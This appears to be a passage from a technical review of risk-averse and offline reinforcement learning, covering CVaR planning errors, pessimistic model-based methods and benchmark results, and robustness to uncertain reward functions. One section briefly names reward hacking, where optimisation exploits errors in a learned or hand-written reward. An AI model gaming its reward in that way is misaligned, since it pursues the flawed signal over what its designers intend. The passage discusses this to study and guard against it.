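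Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that for a policy that depends on y, the calculated value can exceed the true CVaR but never fall below it. An agent that picks the policy with the highest calculated value therefore tends to pick one whose safety the algorithm overestimates. This resembles the selection effect behind model bias, except that it occurs even with a perfect model.

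Godbout and Durand also show that even a better algorithm could not achieve everything claimed for the original, because a single policy based on the state and y cannot always be optimal at several risk levels. In an extended version of the example with three actions, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with y = 0.5, but each requires a different action there. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

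Hau and colleagues find the false assumption in later work by Chapman and colleagues (2019), Stanko and Macek (2019), Ding and Feinberg (2022, 2023) and others, including an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. A related algorithm for another risk measure, entropic value at risk, miscalculates even the risk of a fixed policy.

The theorem about the adversary's budget still holds because it concerns a given policy. The recursion is also still correct for evaluating a policy that does not depend on y. The collision counts on the altered maps are measurements, so they remain valid, but the policy that produced them is no longer known to be optimal.

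Methods that add the reward collected so far, rather than a risk level, to the state are also unaffected. They use the formula for CVaR with a threshold b. For a fixed b, the agent minimises the average shortfall below b, which is an ordinary planning problem once the state includes the running total. It then repeats this for other values of b. These methods need a lot of computation because the running total is continuous and has no natural limits.

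Quantiles also avoid the problem. Hau and colleagues prove that a similar recursion finds the policy with the best quantile. This works because the recursion's inner step maximises over ways to divide the risk level, and two maximisations give the same result in either order.

### Planning with a belief that changes

In all these calculations the agent has one model and keeps it for the whole episode. The Bayes-adaptive formulation lets the agent plan for what it will learn. The state now includes the history h of everything the agent has observed, which determines its posterior over models. The probability of the next state is the average over that posterior,

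p(s′ | s, h, a) = E_M[ p(s′ | s, a, M) | h ],

and after each step the agent adds the new observation to h. An unexpected result at one step therefore changes the predictions for all later ones. This avoids PILCO's shortcut of treating model uncertainty as fresh noise. It also gives information a value, because the agent can compare plans by what they would allow it to do later.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the CVaR of the total return in this formulation. They extend the theorem of Chow and colleagues so that the adversary can divide its budget of 1/α between making bad models more probable and making bad transitions more probable within each model. The objective therefore covers both epistemic and aleatoric risk. Over a single episode, it gives policies B and C the same score.

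The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so Rigter and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures, concentrating on the promising ones. The agent and the adversary take turns in the search tree, and the researchers use a Gaussian process to choose which changes of probability the adversary tries next.

They tested the method on two problems. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It does not know the probability of winning, which has a prior mean of about 0.91 but is likely to be close to either 0 or 1. In a driving task, the agent gets 80 minus its travel time for reaching its destination, and has to learn how long it takes to drive on each of four types of road.

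The baselines were Chow and colleagues' algorithm applied to the full problem with beliefs, the same algorithm applied to a single averaged model, a policy-gradient method, and a risk-neutral tree search. The table gives the CVaR over 2,000 test episodes at the level each cautious method was optimised for.

| Method | Betting, α = 0.03 | Betting, α = 0.2 | Driving, α = 0.03 | Driving, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
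| Risk-averse tree search | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Chow and colleagues, with beliefs | 10.00 | 20.77 | too slow | too slow |
| Chow and colleagues, averaged model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Policy gradient | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| Risk-neutral tree search | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

The averaged model fails badly in the betting game at α = 0.03, where never betting would guarantee 10. In that model, each round is lost independently with probability 1/11, so the chance of six losses in a row is below one in a million. Under the actual prior, each loss makes the next more likely, and the chance is about 1.9%.

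In the betting game at α = 0.2, the cautious methods differ by little more than the standard error of about 1, which is too little to rank them. The tree search has its clearest advantage in the driving task at α = 0.2, but its average return there was 38.3, against 50.2 for the risk-neutral search. Some of this kind of loss in average return may be avoidable. Rigter's thesis shows that several policies can share the best possible CVaR, and gives an algorithm for known environments that picks the one with the highest average return.

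Hau and colleagues count this paper among those affected by the error, because the agent in the search tree also sees the adversary's remaining budget. The measured returns are still valid, but the claim that the tree search came close to the optimum in the betting game is weaker, because it was compared with an algorithm that relies on the same decomposition. Rigter and colleagues also drew every test environment from the agent's prior, so the results don't show how the agent performs when its prior is wrong.

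### What a single trial changes

Learning changes the comparison between A and B. Suppose C is unavailable and the agent has 100 episodes left. B's first return reveals which model is true, so the agent can try B once and then keep the better policy. Its total return is 100 × 14 = 1400 under the good model and −6 + 99 × 10 = 984 under the bad one.

| Strategy over 100 episodes | Good model (0.9) | Bad model (0.1) | Average | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
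|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Always B | 1400 | −600 | 1200 | 400 |
| Try B once, then the better policy | 1400 | 984 | about 1358 | 1192 |
| The same, if a bad trial ends all further reward | 1400 | −6 | about 1259 | 697 |

Compared with always choosing A, the trial risks 16 to gain 400. With N episodes ahead, an agent that maximises the CVaR of the total prefers the trial to A when

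α > 0.1 × (1 + 4/N).

The threshold is 0.5 for a single episode, as before, and 0.104 for 100 episodes. With a penalty on disagreement between the models, the risk weight β at which the agent gives up on B rises from 1/3 to about 2.9. Planning for the worst model still rules out the trial, because 984 is less than 1000.

The agent gets this benefit only if it looks beyond the current episode. If it scores each episode separately at α = 0.2, A gets 10 and B gets 4, so it chooses A every time and never finds out which model is true. If the agent's belief is part of the state, the trial is worth 1192 under both static and step-by-step CVaR, because no uncertainty remains after the first episode.

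One trial is enough here only because B's return has no noise within either model. In the betting game, losing the first round lowers the average probability of winning from 0.91 to 0.45, which doesn't settle whether the agent should continue.

The low price of the trial also depends on being able to return to A. Suppose the bad outcome destroys a robot, and every later episode returns 0. Under the bad model, the trial then leaves the agent 1006 worse off than A instead of 16. The average of 1259 is still above 1000, so a risk-neutral agent would try B anyway. But an agent that maximises CVaR now prefers the trial only if

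α > 0.35 + 0.15/N.

This threshold never falls below 0.35, however many episodes remain, because the possible loss grows with the number of episodes just as the possible gain does. If the irreversible harm is worth less than −2600 in total return, even the average return from trying B is lower than that of A. The agent then needs to learn about B without running it, for example from records of others' attempts.

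## Penalised rewards and cut-off predictions in learning from fixed data

An agent that learns from fixed data avoids dangerous trials, but it also cannot use their results to correct its estimates. If it overestimates a policy's value, the error therefore remains until someone deploys the policy.

In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why learning from fixed data is difficult. The best policy visits different states and actions from the policy that collected the data, and the dataset rarely contains enough examples of every state and action to evaluate all the candidate policies.

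### One choice with unequal data

The smallest example has two actions. The first has an average reward of 1 and the second 0, and each observed reward contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset holds many observations of the first action and only one of the second. An agent that picks the action with the higher observed average chooses the wrong one whenever that single observation is above about 1. This happens about 16% of the time, and more data on the first action doesn't help.

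Chen and colleagues correct this by subtracting a penalty from each average:

b = √( 2 log(4A/δ) / n ),

where A is the number of actions, n is the number of times the action appears in the data, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With two actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 3.19/√n. If the dataset has 1,000 observations of the first action, its score falls by 0.10, while the second action's score falls by 3.19. The second action now wins only if its single observation is above about 4.1, which has a probability of roughly 2 in 100,000.

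Suppose the records contain so many runs of policy A that its return of 10 is beyond doubt. They also contain n runs of a new policy whose recorded returns average 12 with a standard deviation of 6, the same as policy C's. A penalty of two standard errors is 12/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

| Runs of the new policy | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 16 | 3 | 9 |
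| 36 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| 400 | 0.6 | 11.4 |

The agent stays with A until it has more than 36 runs of the new policy. If the new policy's true average is only 8 and its returns are normally distributed, an agent with four runs and no penalty would wrongly adopt it 25% of the time. With the penalty, the four runs have to average more than 16, which happens 0.4% of the time. But if the true average is 12, making the new policy better than A, the agent with the penalty adopts it only 9% of the time after four runs.

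The guarantee takes three steps to prove. Suppose that every estimate lies within its own penalty of the true value. Then, for any action a,

- the true value of a is at most its estimate plus b, which equals its penalised score plus 2b;
- the penalised score of a is at most that of the chosen action, because the agent chose the highest;
- the penalised score of the chosen action is at most its true value.

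So the chosen action is worse than action a by at most twice the penalty on a, whatever the penalties on the other actions. The data on bad actions can be sparse, because a large penalty only makes the agent less likely to pick them. The agent needs plenty of data on just one good action. If the best action appears only once in the records, the agent may never choose it, but it will still do nearly as well as the best action that the records cover well.

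### Covering one good policy

In a task with many steps, the records have to cover everything that a good policy does along the way. Chen and colleagues measure this with the coefficient

C* = max over (s, a) of d*(s, a) / d_data(s, a),

where d* is the share of time that the optimal policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and d_data is that pair's share of the dataset. If the optimal policy spends 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, C* is at least 20. It equals 1 if the data look exactly like optimal behaviour.

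They analyse an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities from counts and subtracts a penalty each time it updates the value of a state and action. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of recorded transitions it needs is proportional to

S C* / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor and ε is the accepted shortfall from the best possible return. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in general.

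Older analyses required the data to cover every policy, whereas C* concerns only the optimal one. The formula also doesn't depend on the number of actions. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million transition probabilities, but the formula can require far fewer observations. A pessimistic agent can therefore find a good policy with too little data to learn an accurate model, because it doesn't need to know how the environment works in places the optimal policy doesn't visit.

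The penalty that achieves this rate has a main term proportional to √(variance/n), where n is the number of observations and the variance is that of the next state's estimated value, plus a smaller term that shrinks as 1/n. An action whose recorded outcomes are all about equally good therefore needs fewer observations before its penalty becomes small.

The guarantee is hard to use in practice because C* depends on the unknown optimal policy, so nobody can calculate it from the dataset. The algorithm runs without it, but an engineer must estimate coverage indirectly to judge how good the result is. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such guarantees, recommends making this estimate before any deployment. If coverage looks poor, he advises using the data only to estimate a range for each policy's return, and waiting for more data before deploying a new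 policy. If the optimal policy uses a state-action pair that never appears in the data, C* is infinite, and no amount of data that also lacks that pair can guarantee a result close to the optimum without further assumptions.

### How model error adds up along a path

Counts don't help when states are continuous, because the same state almost never occurs twice. Penalties for learned models rely instead on an identity that holds for any model. Let P be the real transition function and P̂ the model's, and let V(s) be the value of state s in the real environment under a given policy. For simplicity, suppose the agent knows the rewards.

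Imagine an episode in which the first t transitions come from the model and the rest from the real environment. With t = 0, its expected return is the policy's true return. As t grows, it approaches the return that the model predicts. Moving the switch one step later replaces a single real transition with a simulated one, and the change in expected return is the model's error at that step. Adding up the changes gives

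model return − true return = Σ_t γ^(t+1) E_model[G(s_t, a_t)],

with G(s, a) = Σ_s′ (P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) V(s′).

Now suppose that the agent has an uncertainty estimate u(s, a) and a weight λ such that γ|G(s, a)| never exceeds λu(s, a). Then

true return ≥ E_model[ Σ_t γ^t (r_t − λ u(s_t, a_t)) ].

The agent can simulate everything on the right-hand side, and by maximising it, the agent maximises a guaranteed lower bound on the policy's expected return in the real environment. Chen and colleagues prove a corresponding bound for count-based penalties that holds with high probability.

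The expectation is taken over the path that the policy follows in the model, so the agent is penalised only for the uncertain states on that path. An error also matters only if it changes the value of the next state. If the model predicts the wrong next state but the policy would do equally well from the correct one, G is zero.

This penalty needs a u that is large enough everywhere, instead of the posterior that the penalty of Depeweg and colleagues needs. Such a u is just as hard to obtain, because the true errors are unknown.

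### Penalties, boundaries and adversaries

MOPO (Yu et al., 2020) applies the inequality directly. It subtracts λu from every simulated reward and then trains a policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026), such methods usually set u to the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions. This choice does not guarantee the inequality, because if all the ensemble's members make the same mistake, the standard deviation is zero and so is the penalty.

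In MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020), a state-action pair instead leads to a terminal state with a large penalty if the models disagree about it by more than a threshold. The rewards for all other pairs stay the same.

Suppose an agent can take one of two ten-step routes. The first has a reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1 at each step. The second has a reward of 1.4 at each step, with an uncertainty of 2 at three steps and 0.1 at the rest. Without discounting, MOPO scores the routes at 10 − λ and 14 − 6.7λ, so the agent takes the second route if λ is below 0.70. With a threshold of 1, MOReL ends the second route at its first uncertain step, and the agent rejects it however much reward follows. With a threshold of 2.5, the second route scores the full 14, with no deduction for uncertainty. High rewards can therefore make up for uncertainty under a reward penalty but never under a cut-off, whose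 effect depends entirely on where the engineer sets the threshold.

RAMBO (2022), which Rigter presents as a scalable way to plan for the worst plausible model, needs no explicit uncertainty estimate. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy in the model and changing the model to make that policy perform worse. The model must still fit the recorded transitions, so it can hardly change where data are plentiful, but it can predict bad outcomes for actions that the data do not cover. Earlier adversarial methods trained a second policy to disturb the agent, whereas RAMBO uses the model as the adversary. Like other worst-case planning methods, it averages over the noise within each model.

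### One risk measure for ignorance and noise

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, take the opposite view of noise. They argue that an agent should avoid a bad outcome whether it would come from ignorance or from chance, and that a single risk measure can take care of both. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of neural networks and simulates each step as follows:

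1. It takes a state and the policy's action, and draws ten possible next states from the ensemble.
2. It ranks them by their estimated value.
3. It raises the probability of the bad ones according to the risk measure. CVaR with α = 0.5 keeps only the worst five, and α = 0.9 discards only the best one.
4. It draws the next state from what remains and adds the transition to a synthetic dataset.

An ordinary learning algorithm then trains the policy and a value estimate on batches that are half real and half synthetic.

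The ten candidates differ because the models disagree and because each model predicts some noise. Suppose the models' average predictions have a standard deviation of σ_E, each model adds noise with a standard deviation of σ_A, both are normally distributed, and value changes in proportion to the state with slope K. Rigter and colleagues show that CVaR then lowers the value of the next state by

c |K| √(σ_E² + σ_A²),

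where c depends only on α. It is about 1.75 at α = 0.1, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 0.195 at α = 0.9.

They illustrate the effect with a single-step task. Standard model-based learning chose an action of 1, which lay outside the data and which the model overrated. Within the data, an action of 0.4 had the best average, but its outcomes were noisy. With α = 0.1, the risk-averse agent chose −0.35, where the data were good and the noise was low.

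The formula has the same square root as the penalty on total deviation, so here too a lot of noise can hide a large disagreement between the models. In a single episode, 1R2R does not distinguish B from C, since both have a CVaR of 14 − 2/α when α is at least 0.1.

1R2R takes the same shortcut as PILCO, drawing a new model at every step, but its step-by-step risk measure compensates for this. Suppose each of 100 steps adds an uncertain amount with a standard deviation of σ. Applying CVaR at each step subtracts cσ each time, for some constant c, or 100cσ in total. A CVaR of the total would subtract the same amount if one persistent model error caused all the uncertainty, but only a tenth as much if the uncertainty came from independent noise, which mostly cancels out.

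For noise, α = 0.9 at each of 100 steps is therefore about as cautious as α = 0.065 applied once to the whole episode. This may be why mild settings worked best. Rigter and colleagues settled on α = 0.9 for 9 of the 12 standard datasets in their experiments.

### Looking less far ahead

An agent can also reduce the effect of model error by giving less weight to the distant future. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model misplaces 1% of the probability at every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100, the one-step error G can be as large as 1, and the discounted sum of errors can reach 99, so the predicted return barely constrains the real one. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10 and the sum of errors is at most 0.9.

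Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that a policy planned with a lower discount factor can perform better in the real environment than one planned with the true discount factor. They attributed this to reduced overfitting. When distant rewards count for less, fewer policies can be optimal, so the search has fewer chances to find one that exploits an error in the model.

A lower discount factor also gives less weight to harm that arrives late. An action with a reward of 1 now and −10 fifty steps later has a discounted value of −5.1 at γ = 0.99, but +0.95 at γ = 0.9. Lowering the discount factor is therefore unsuitable when the main danger develops slowly, such as wear in a machine or the side effects of a long treatment.

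Shorter roll-outs limit how far the agent simulates without changing the discount factor. The agent starts from a recorded state, simulates a few steps and uses a value estimate for everything after that, so errors in the predicted states have few steps over which to compound. However, the value estimate still covers the distant future and can be wrong where data are scarce. In 1R2R, Rigter and colleagues tried roll-outs of one and five steps. When they switched off the reweighting and kept the roll-outs short, the value estimates diverged on several datasets, so short roll-outs were not enough by themselves.

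A fixed length also ends every roll-out after the same number of steps, whether or not it has left the data. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stop each roll-out when it becomes unreliable. They train a network that assigns every combination of state, action and next state a number called energy, which is low for transitions like those in the data. Learning a sharp boundary requires false examples that are hard to tell from real ones, which they create by slightly altering real next states in a compressed representation. During planning, the algorithm searches for next states with low energy and ends the roll-out if even the lowest energy it finds is above a threshold.

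Their update rule sets the value of the future after such a stop to zero. This discourages the agent from leaving the data only if it could otherwise expect a positive return. In a task where every step has a negative reward, zero would be the highest value available, so the agent would gain by leaving. MOReL's large terminal penalty avoids this problem.

For roll-outs that continue, Fang and colleagues subtract a penalty for disagreement about the value of the next state, not about the state itself. This fits the identity above, in which an error matters only through its effect on value. Their model can also represent transitions with several separate outcomes. If a robot either clears a step or trips on it, a model that predicts a single bell curve would centre its prediction halfway between the two, where the robot never ends up. Rigter and colleagues name the single bell curve as a limitation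 of 1R2R.

### 1R2R on deterministic and stochastic tasks

The standard D4RL tasks involve three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, with four datasets each. The tasks are deterministic, so any benefit of risk aversion must come from avoiding model errors. Rigter and colleagues measured average performance over five training runs, again on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

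One version of 1R2R uses the Wang risk measure, which reweights all outcomes instead of discarding the best. On the datasets from a random policy, it scored 35.5, 31.8 and 8.1 on the three robots. Without reweighting, HalfCheetah scored 38.6, but training diverged in at least one run on each of the other two. On the "medium-replay" datasets, which record the training of a mediocre policy, the scores were 65.6, 93.2 and 88.4 with reweighting and 65.9, 55.3 and 92.7 without it. Risk aversion thus kept training stable on the random datasets and greatly improved Hopper's medium-replay score, but made little difference where ordinary training already worked.

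For the stochastic tasks, the measure was the average return over the worst tenth of episodes. In the first task, an agent has to change 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline, at an exchange rate that starts near 1 and drifts upwards with random fluctuations. In the second, it chooses drug doses for a simulated HIV patient every 20 days, and the drugs' effectiveness varies at random. CODAC, a rival risk-averse method that doesn't use a model, learns the whole distribution of returns and lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions.

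| Method | Currency, worst tenth | Currency, average | HIV, worst tenth | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R (CVaR) | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without reweighting | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the currency task, reweighting doubled the score in the worst tenth and lowered the average by about a fifth. Almost all of this protection remained when 1R2R used a single model, so it came mostly from avoiding noise rather than model errors. RAMBO, which ignores noise, did badly in the worst tenth.

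The simplest cautious strategy is to exchange all the money at once. The starting rate averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score of 100 stands for 135 units, so this strategy would score 74.1 on average and 67.6 in the worst tenth. CODAC's scores are nearly identical, which suggests that it learned this strategy. 1R2R earned more on average but did worse in the worst tenth, the measure for which Rigter and colleagues had tuned it.

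In the HIV task, 1R2R and RAMBO did about equally well on both measures, although only 1R2R is averse to noise. The ensemble seems to have mattered more here. With a single model, the tail score fell from 53.9 to 47.3, and its standard deviation across training runs rose from 0.5 to 12.4.

The last set of tests added random pushes, like gusts of wind, to Hopper and Walker2D. The next table shows the worst-tenth scores, averaged over the two robots and two strengths of wind. CQL and TD3+BC are risk-neutral, model-free methods. CQL lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, and TD3+BC keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

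| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R (CVaR) | 31.2 | 42.9 | 36.6 |
| CODAC | 32.4 | 34.4 | 36.5 |
| RAMBO | 25.5 | 36.2 | 25.6 |
| CQL | 36.8 | 31.5 | 58.9 |
| TD3+BC | 35.5 | 29.6 | 58.5 |

Rigter and colleagues conclude that 1R2R with CVaR performs best on the first two types of data. The averages support this for medium-replay, the most varied data. On the medium datasets, which come from a single mediocre policy, 1R2R was close to the best method in three of four cases. In the fourth, Walker2D in strong wind, it scored 19.4, while TD3+BC scored 48.2.

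The two risk-neutral methods were far ahead on the medium-expert datasets, which combine data from a mediocre policy and an expert one. If half the data come from the expert, C* is only about 2, so the theory gives no reason to expect a pessimistic model-based method to fail. The neural networks may be the cause. Rigter and colleagues cite earlier evidence that model-based methods struggle with data from several distinct policies.

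Other results also suggest that risk aversion was only part of what made 1R2R work. On the six windy Walker2D datasets, its worst-tenth score averaged 28.5. This fell to 7.2 when the agent trained only on synthetic data, so the real half of each batch was essential, even though the real transitions are not reweighted and the theory doesn't include them. Using 15 models instead of 5, which should estimate the uncertainty better, lowered the average to 23.6.

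Rigter and colleagues also chose α and the roll-out length for each dataset by testing six combinations in the real environment. They tuned the other methods in a similar way, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But an engineer who has only a fixed dataset cannot tune this way and will probably get lower scores.

### Model-based methods since then

Scores from these years are now mainly of historical interest, and they were never easy to compare. MOPO averages 36.7 over the 12 deterministic datasets in Rigter and colleagues' table, while Luis and colleagues' own 2023 implementation averaged 66.8 on 12 datasets from the same collection. This gap is larger than most differences between algorithms.

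In 2026, Lin and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results for their method, PhyB, on D4RL and on stochastic tasks, using the same settings for every dataset. Fang and colleagues reported that their method earned higher returns than earlier ones, especially with sparse data or irregular dynamics. Both claims come from the methods' developers. If PhyB's results hold up, its fixed settings are an important advance because they remove the need to tune in the real environment.

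PhyB replaces the prediction of the most pessimistic model with a weighted average over several pessimistic ones. For each state and action, it ranks N sampled models by the value they predict for the next step, keeps the lowest k, and weights each in proportion to exp(−q/c), where q is the predicted value and c is a constant. Suppose five models predict 10, 9, 8, 6 and 2. With k = 3 and c = 4, the weights on 8, 6 and 2 are 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63, and the score is 3.8, compared with a plain average of 7 and a worst case of 2. If c is very large, the weights become nearly equal and the score approaches the CVaR over models at α = k/N. Lin and colleagues prove that raising k never makes the agent more pessimistic and that raising N never makes it less pessimistic on average, so an engineer can adjust the caution in small steps.

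Their guarantee is weaker than they suggest. They describe the score as a strict lower bound on the true return if the sampled models are certain to include the real dynamics. However, their inequality still allows the score to exceed the true return by up to

c γ log k / (1 − γ),

which is zero only if k = 1 or c = 0. At γ = 0.99 and k = 3, it is about 109c. The example with five models shows why: if the model that predicts 2 is the correct one, a score of 3.8 is too high. Only planning for the worst of the models would rule this out.

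## Uncertainty about the reward

An agent can be as uncertain about how good the results of its actions are as about where those actions lead, because people either write the reward function by hand or fit it to human judgements, and both methods leave errors. Optimisation exploits these errors, which researchers call reward hacking, just as it exploits errors in the transitions. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats reward hacking as a case of making decisions with a misspecified model, a description that also fits model bias.

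Errors in the reward are harder to correct than errors in the transition model. An agent that tries policy B finds out from one episode which transition model is true. If its reward function is wrong, it sees where B leads but scores the result with the same wrong function. More experience doesn't correct the error, so the agent needs new information from people.

### Inverse reward design

An engineer usually writes a reward function with certain environments in mind and adjusts it until the agent behaves well there. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) conclude that an agent should treat this reward function as evidence about what the engineer wants, and only for situations that occur in those environments. In their example, a robot has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The engineer never thinks of lava, so the reward function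 gives it an arbitrary value.

They assume that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in training:

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(κ E[R* | r̃, training]).

Here r̃ is the reward function the designer wrote and r* is the one she intended. The expectation is the return, measured by r*, of an agent that optimises r̃ in the training environment. A larger κ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over r*.

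If the training environment has no lava, the value of lava under r* cannot affect any return there, so this value drops out of the formula and its posterior equals its prior. The robot therefore learns that the designer dislikes grass but nothing about lava, even if r̃ assigns lava an explicit value.

Computing the exact posterior requires solving a planning problem for every reward function the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by sampling some of these functions or by optimising r̃ in the training environment and treating the resulting behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it κ times.

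A robot can be uncertain about the reward for lava and still drive through it. When the transitions are known, averaging over reward functions gives the same plan as using the average reward function. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the direct route takes six steps with two of them on lava, and a detour takes ten. Each lava cell adds a reward that is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The direct route then returns −6 on average and the detour −10, so a robot that maximizes the average return drives through the lava. In the worst case the direct route returns −26, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

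Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst of a sample of reward functions. The agent can take this minimum once for the whole route or separately at each step. The per-step minimum is more pessimistic because, like a rectangular uncertainty set, it can combine the worst parts of different reward functions. It still worked much better in their tests, probably because it makes up for a poor sample. Suppose two unfamiliar terrains are each terrible under a tenth of the reward functions, independently of each other. In a sample of 20, the chance that at least one function rates a given terrain as terrible is 88%, but the chance that at least one rates both as terrible is only 18%.

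"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test map one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In the hardest versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the designed reward literally. All methods did much worse when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

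The measure was the share of runs that touched lava, so a robot that avoided all unfamiliar ground would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also fails if none of the reward functions it considers is close to the true one. They suggest that the agent should ask the designer about what it doesn't know instead of only avoiding it. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) let the agent choose informative questions about which of several reward functions the designer prefers, and report substantially better results in test environments.

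### Mixing the average and the tail

Worst-case planning gives even a very improbable reward function full influence once it appears in the sample. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) instead uses the soft-robust objective, which puts weight w on CVaR and 1 − w on the average. Here V is the policy's expected return under a reward function drawn from the posterior. A linear program finds the best policy efficiently if the transitions are known, but the problem is NP-hard if they are uncertain.

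That program needs known transitions and a finite list of states. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove both requirements with an algorithm called PG-BROIL. It runs the current policy, scores the same episodes under every sampled reward function, and finds the α-quantile of the expected returns. It then follows a weighted sum of the gradients for the individual reward functions. A function with posterior probability p has the weight

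- p(1 − w) if the policy's return under it is above the quantile;
- p(1 − w + w/α) if the return is at or below it.

With α = 0.05 and w = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.8 and 4.8, so the reward functions under which the policy does badly count six times as much as the others. Considering more reward functions takes more computation but no more experience, because the same episodes can be used to evaluate all of them, whereas each hypothesis about the transitions would need its own roll-outs.

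In a navigation test, the robot could cross grey areas that gave an average bonus of 5 per step but carried a 5% probability of a penalty of 500. As w increased, the robot went from cutting straight through these areas to avoiding them almost entirely. With w = 1, learning became unstable, and the policy was worse than the one for w = 0.8 in both average and CVaR.

In a harder test, a simulated robot had to learn to collect trash and stay out of a grey border from only three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. In the preferred demonstrations, the robot also spent more time in the white area, so the comparisons fitted both a reward for collecting trash and a reward for just being in the white area. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

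| Method | Trash collected | Steps in the grey border |
|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| Average reward over the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Copying the demonstrated actions | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| CVaR over episodes, single reward | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The average reward function gave the white area about the same value as trash, so an agent that used it had little reason to collect anything. Many of the sampled functions gave the white area a negative value, so the cautious agent could not score well by staying there. Caution improved performance on the real task in this case because collecting trash was good under most of the sampled functions. The method that applied CVaR to episodes under a single reward did badly, much like the agents that were cautious within a single estimated model.

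Javed and colleagues report results for the value of w that worked best, which someone who doesn't know the true reward could not have picked. They did the same for the video game Boxing, where PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 points and none of the five other methods averaged more than 1.7. In a test with a robot arm, the demonstrations contained no information about one region of the table. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps per episode in that region, compared with 13.5 for a policy trained on the average reward. It also spent 102 steps at the target, compared with 94.5, but with three training runs and standard deviations above 60, this difference is little evidence that PG-BROIL does better there.

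### Worse than what?

All of these methods compare returns across reward functions, so adding a constant to every return under one hypothesis can reverse a risk-averse agent's choice, even though it doesn't change which policies are best under that hypothesis.

The good and bad models from the example with policies A and B can also represent two hypotheses about the reward. The right-hand columns add 20 to both policies' returns under the bad hypothesis.

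| | A | B | A, shifted | B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good hypothesis (0.9) | 10 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Bad hypothesis (0.1) | 10 | −6 | 30 | 14 |
| Average | 10 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Worst case | 10 | −6 | 10 | 14 |

Both before and after the shift, A scores 16 more than B under the bad hypothesis, and B scores 2 more on average. But the safe choice changes from A to B, whether the agent measures risk by standard deviation, worst case or CVaR. If the constant is arbitrary, then which option counts as safe is arbitrary too.

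The agent therefore has to measure returns relative to a reference policy. If it subtracts A's return under each hypothesis, B scores +4 and −16 with or without the shift, and A scores 0, so the worst case favours A. If it subtracts B's return instead, A scores −4 and +16, and the worst case favours B. The reference policy has no risk because it always scores 0, and another policy beats it in the worst case only if it is better under every hypothesis. So the reference should be a policy that people already know is acceptable.

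Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three references. Using the initial state makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. Using the typical behaviour from training makes it fall back on that behaviour. The third option compares each route with all other routes under the same reward function. Typical training behaviour worked best on their maps, which they attribute to the training and test maps being similar. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. Javed and colleagues describe a version of their objective that subtracts the return of an expert, usually estimated from demonstrations.

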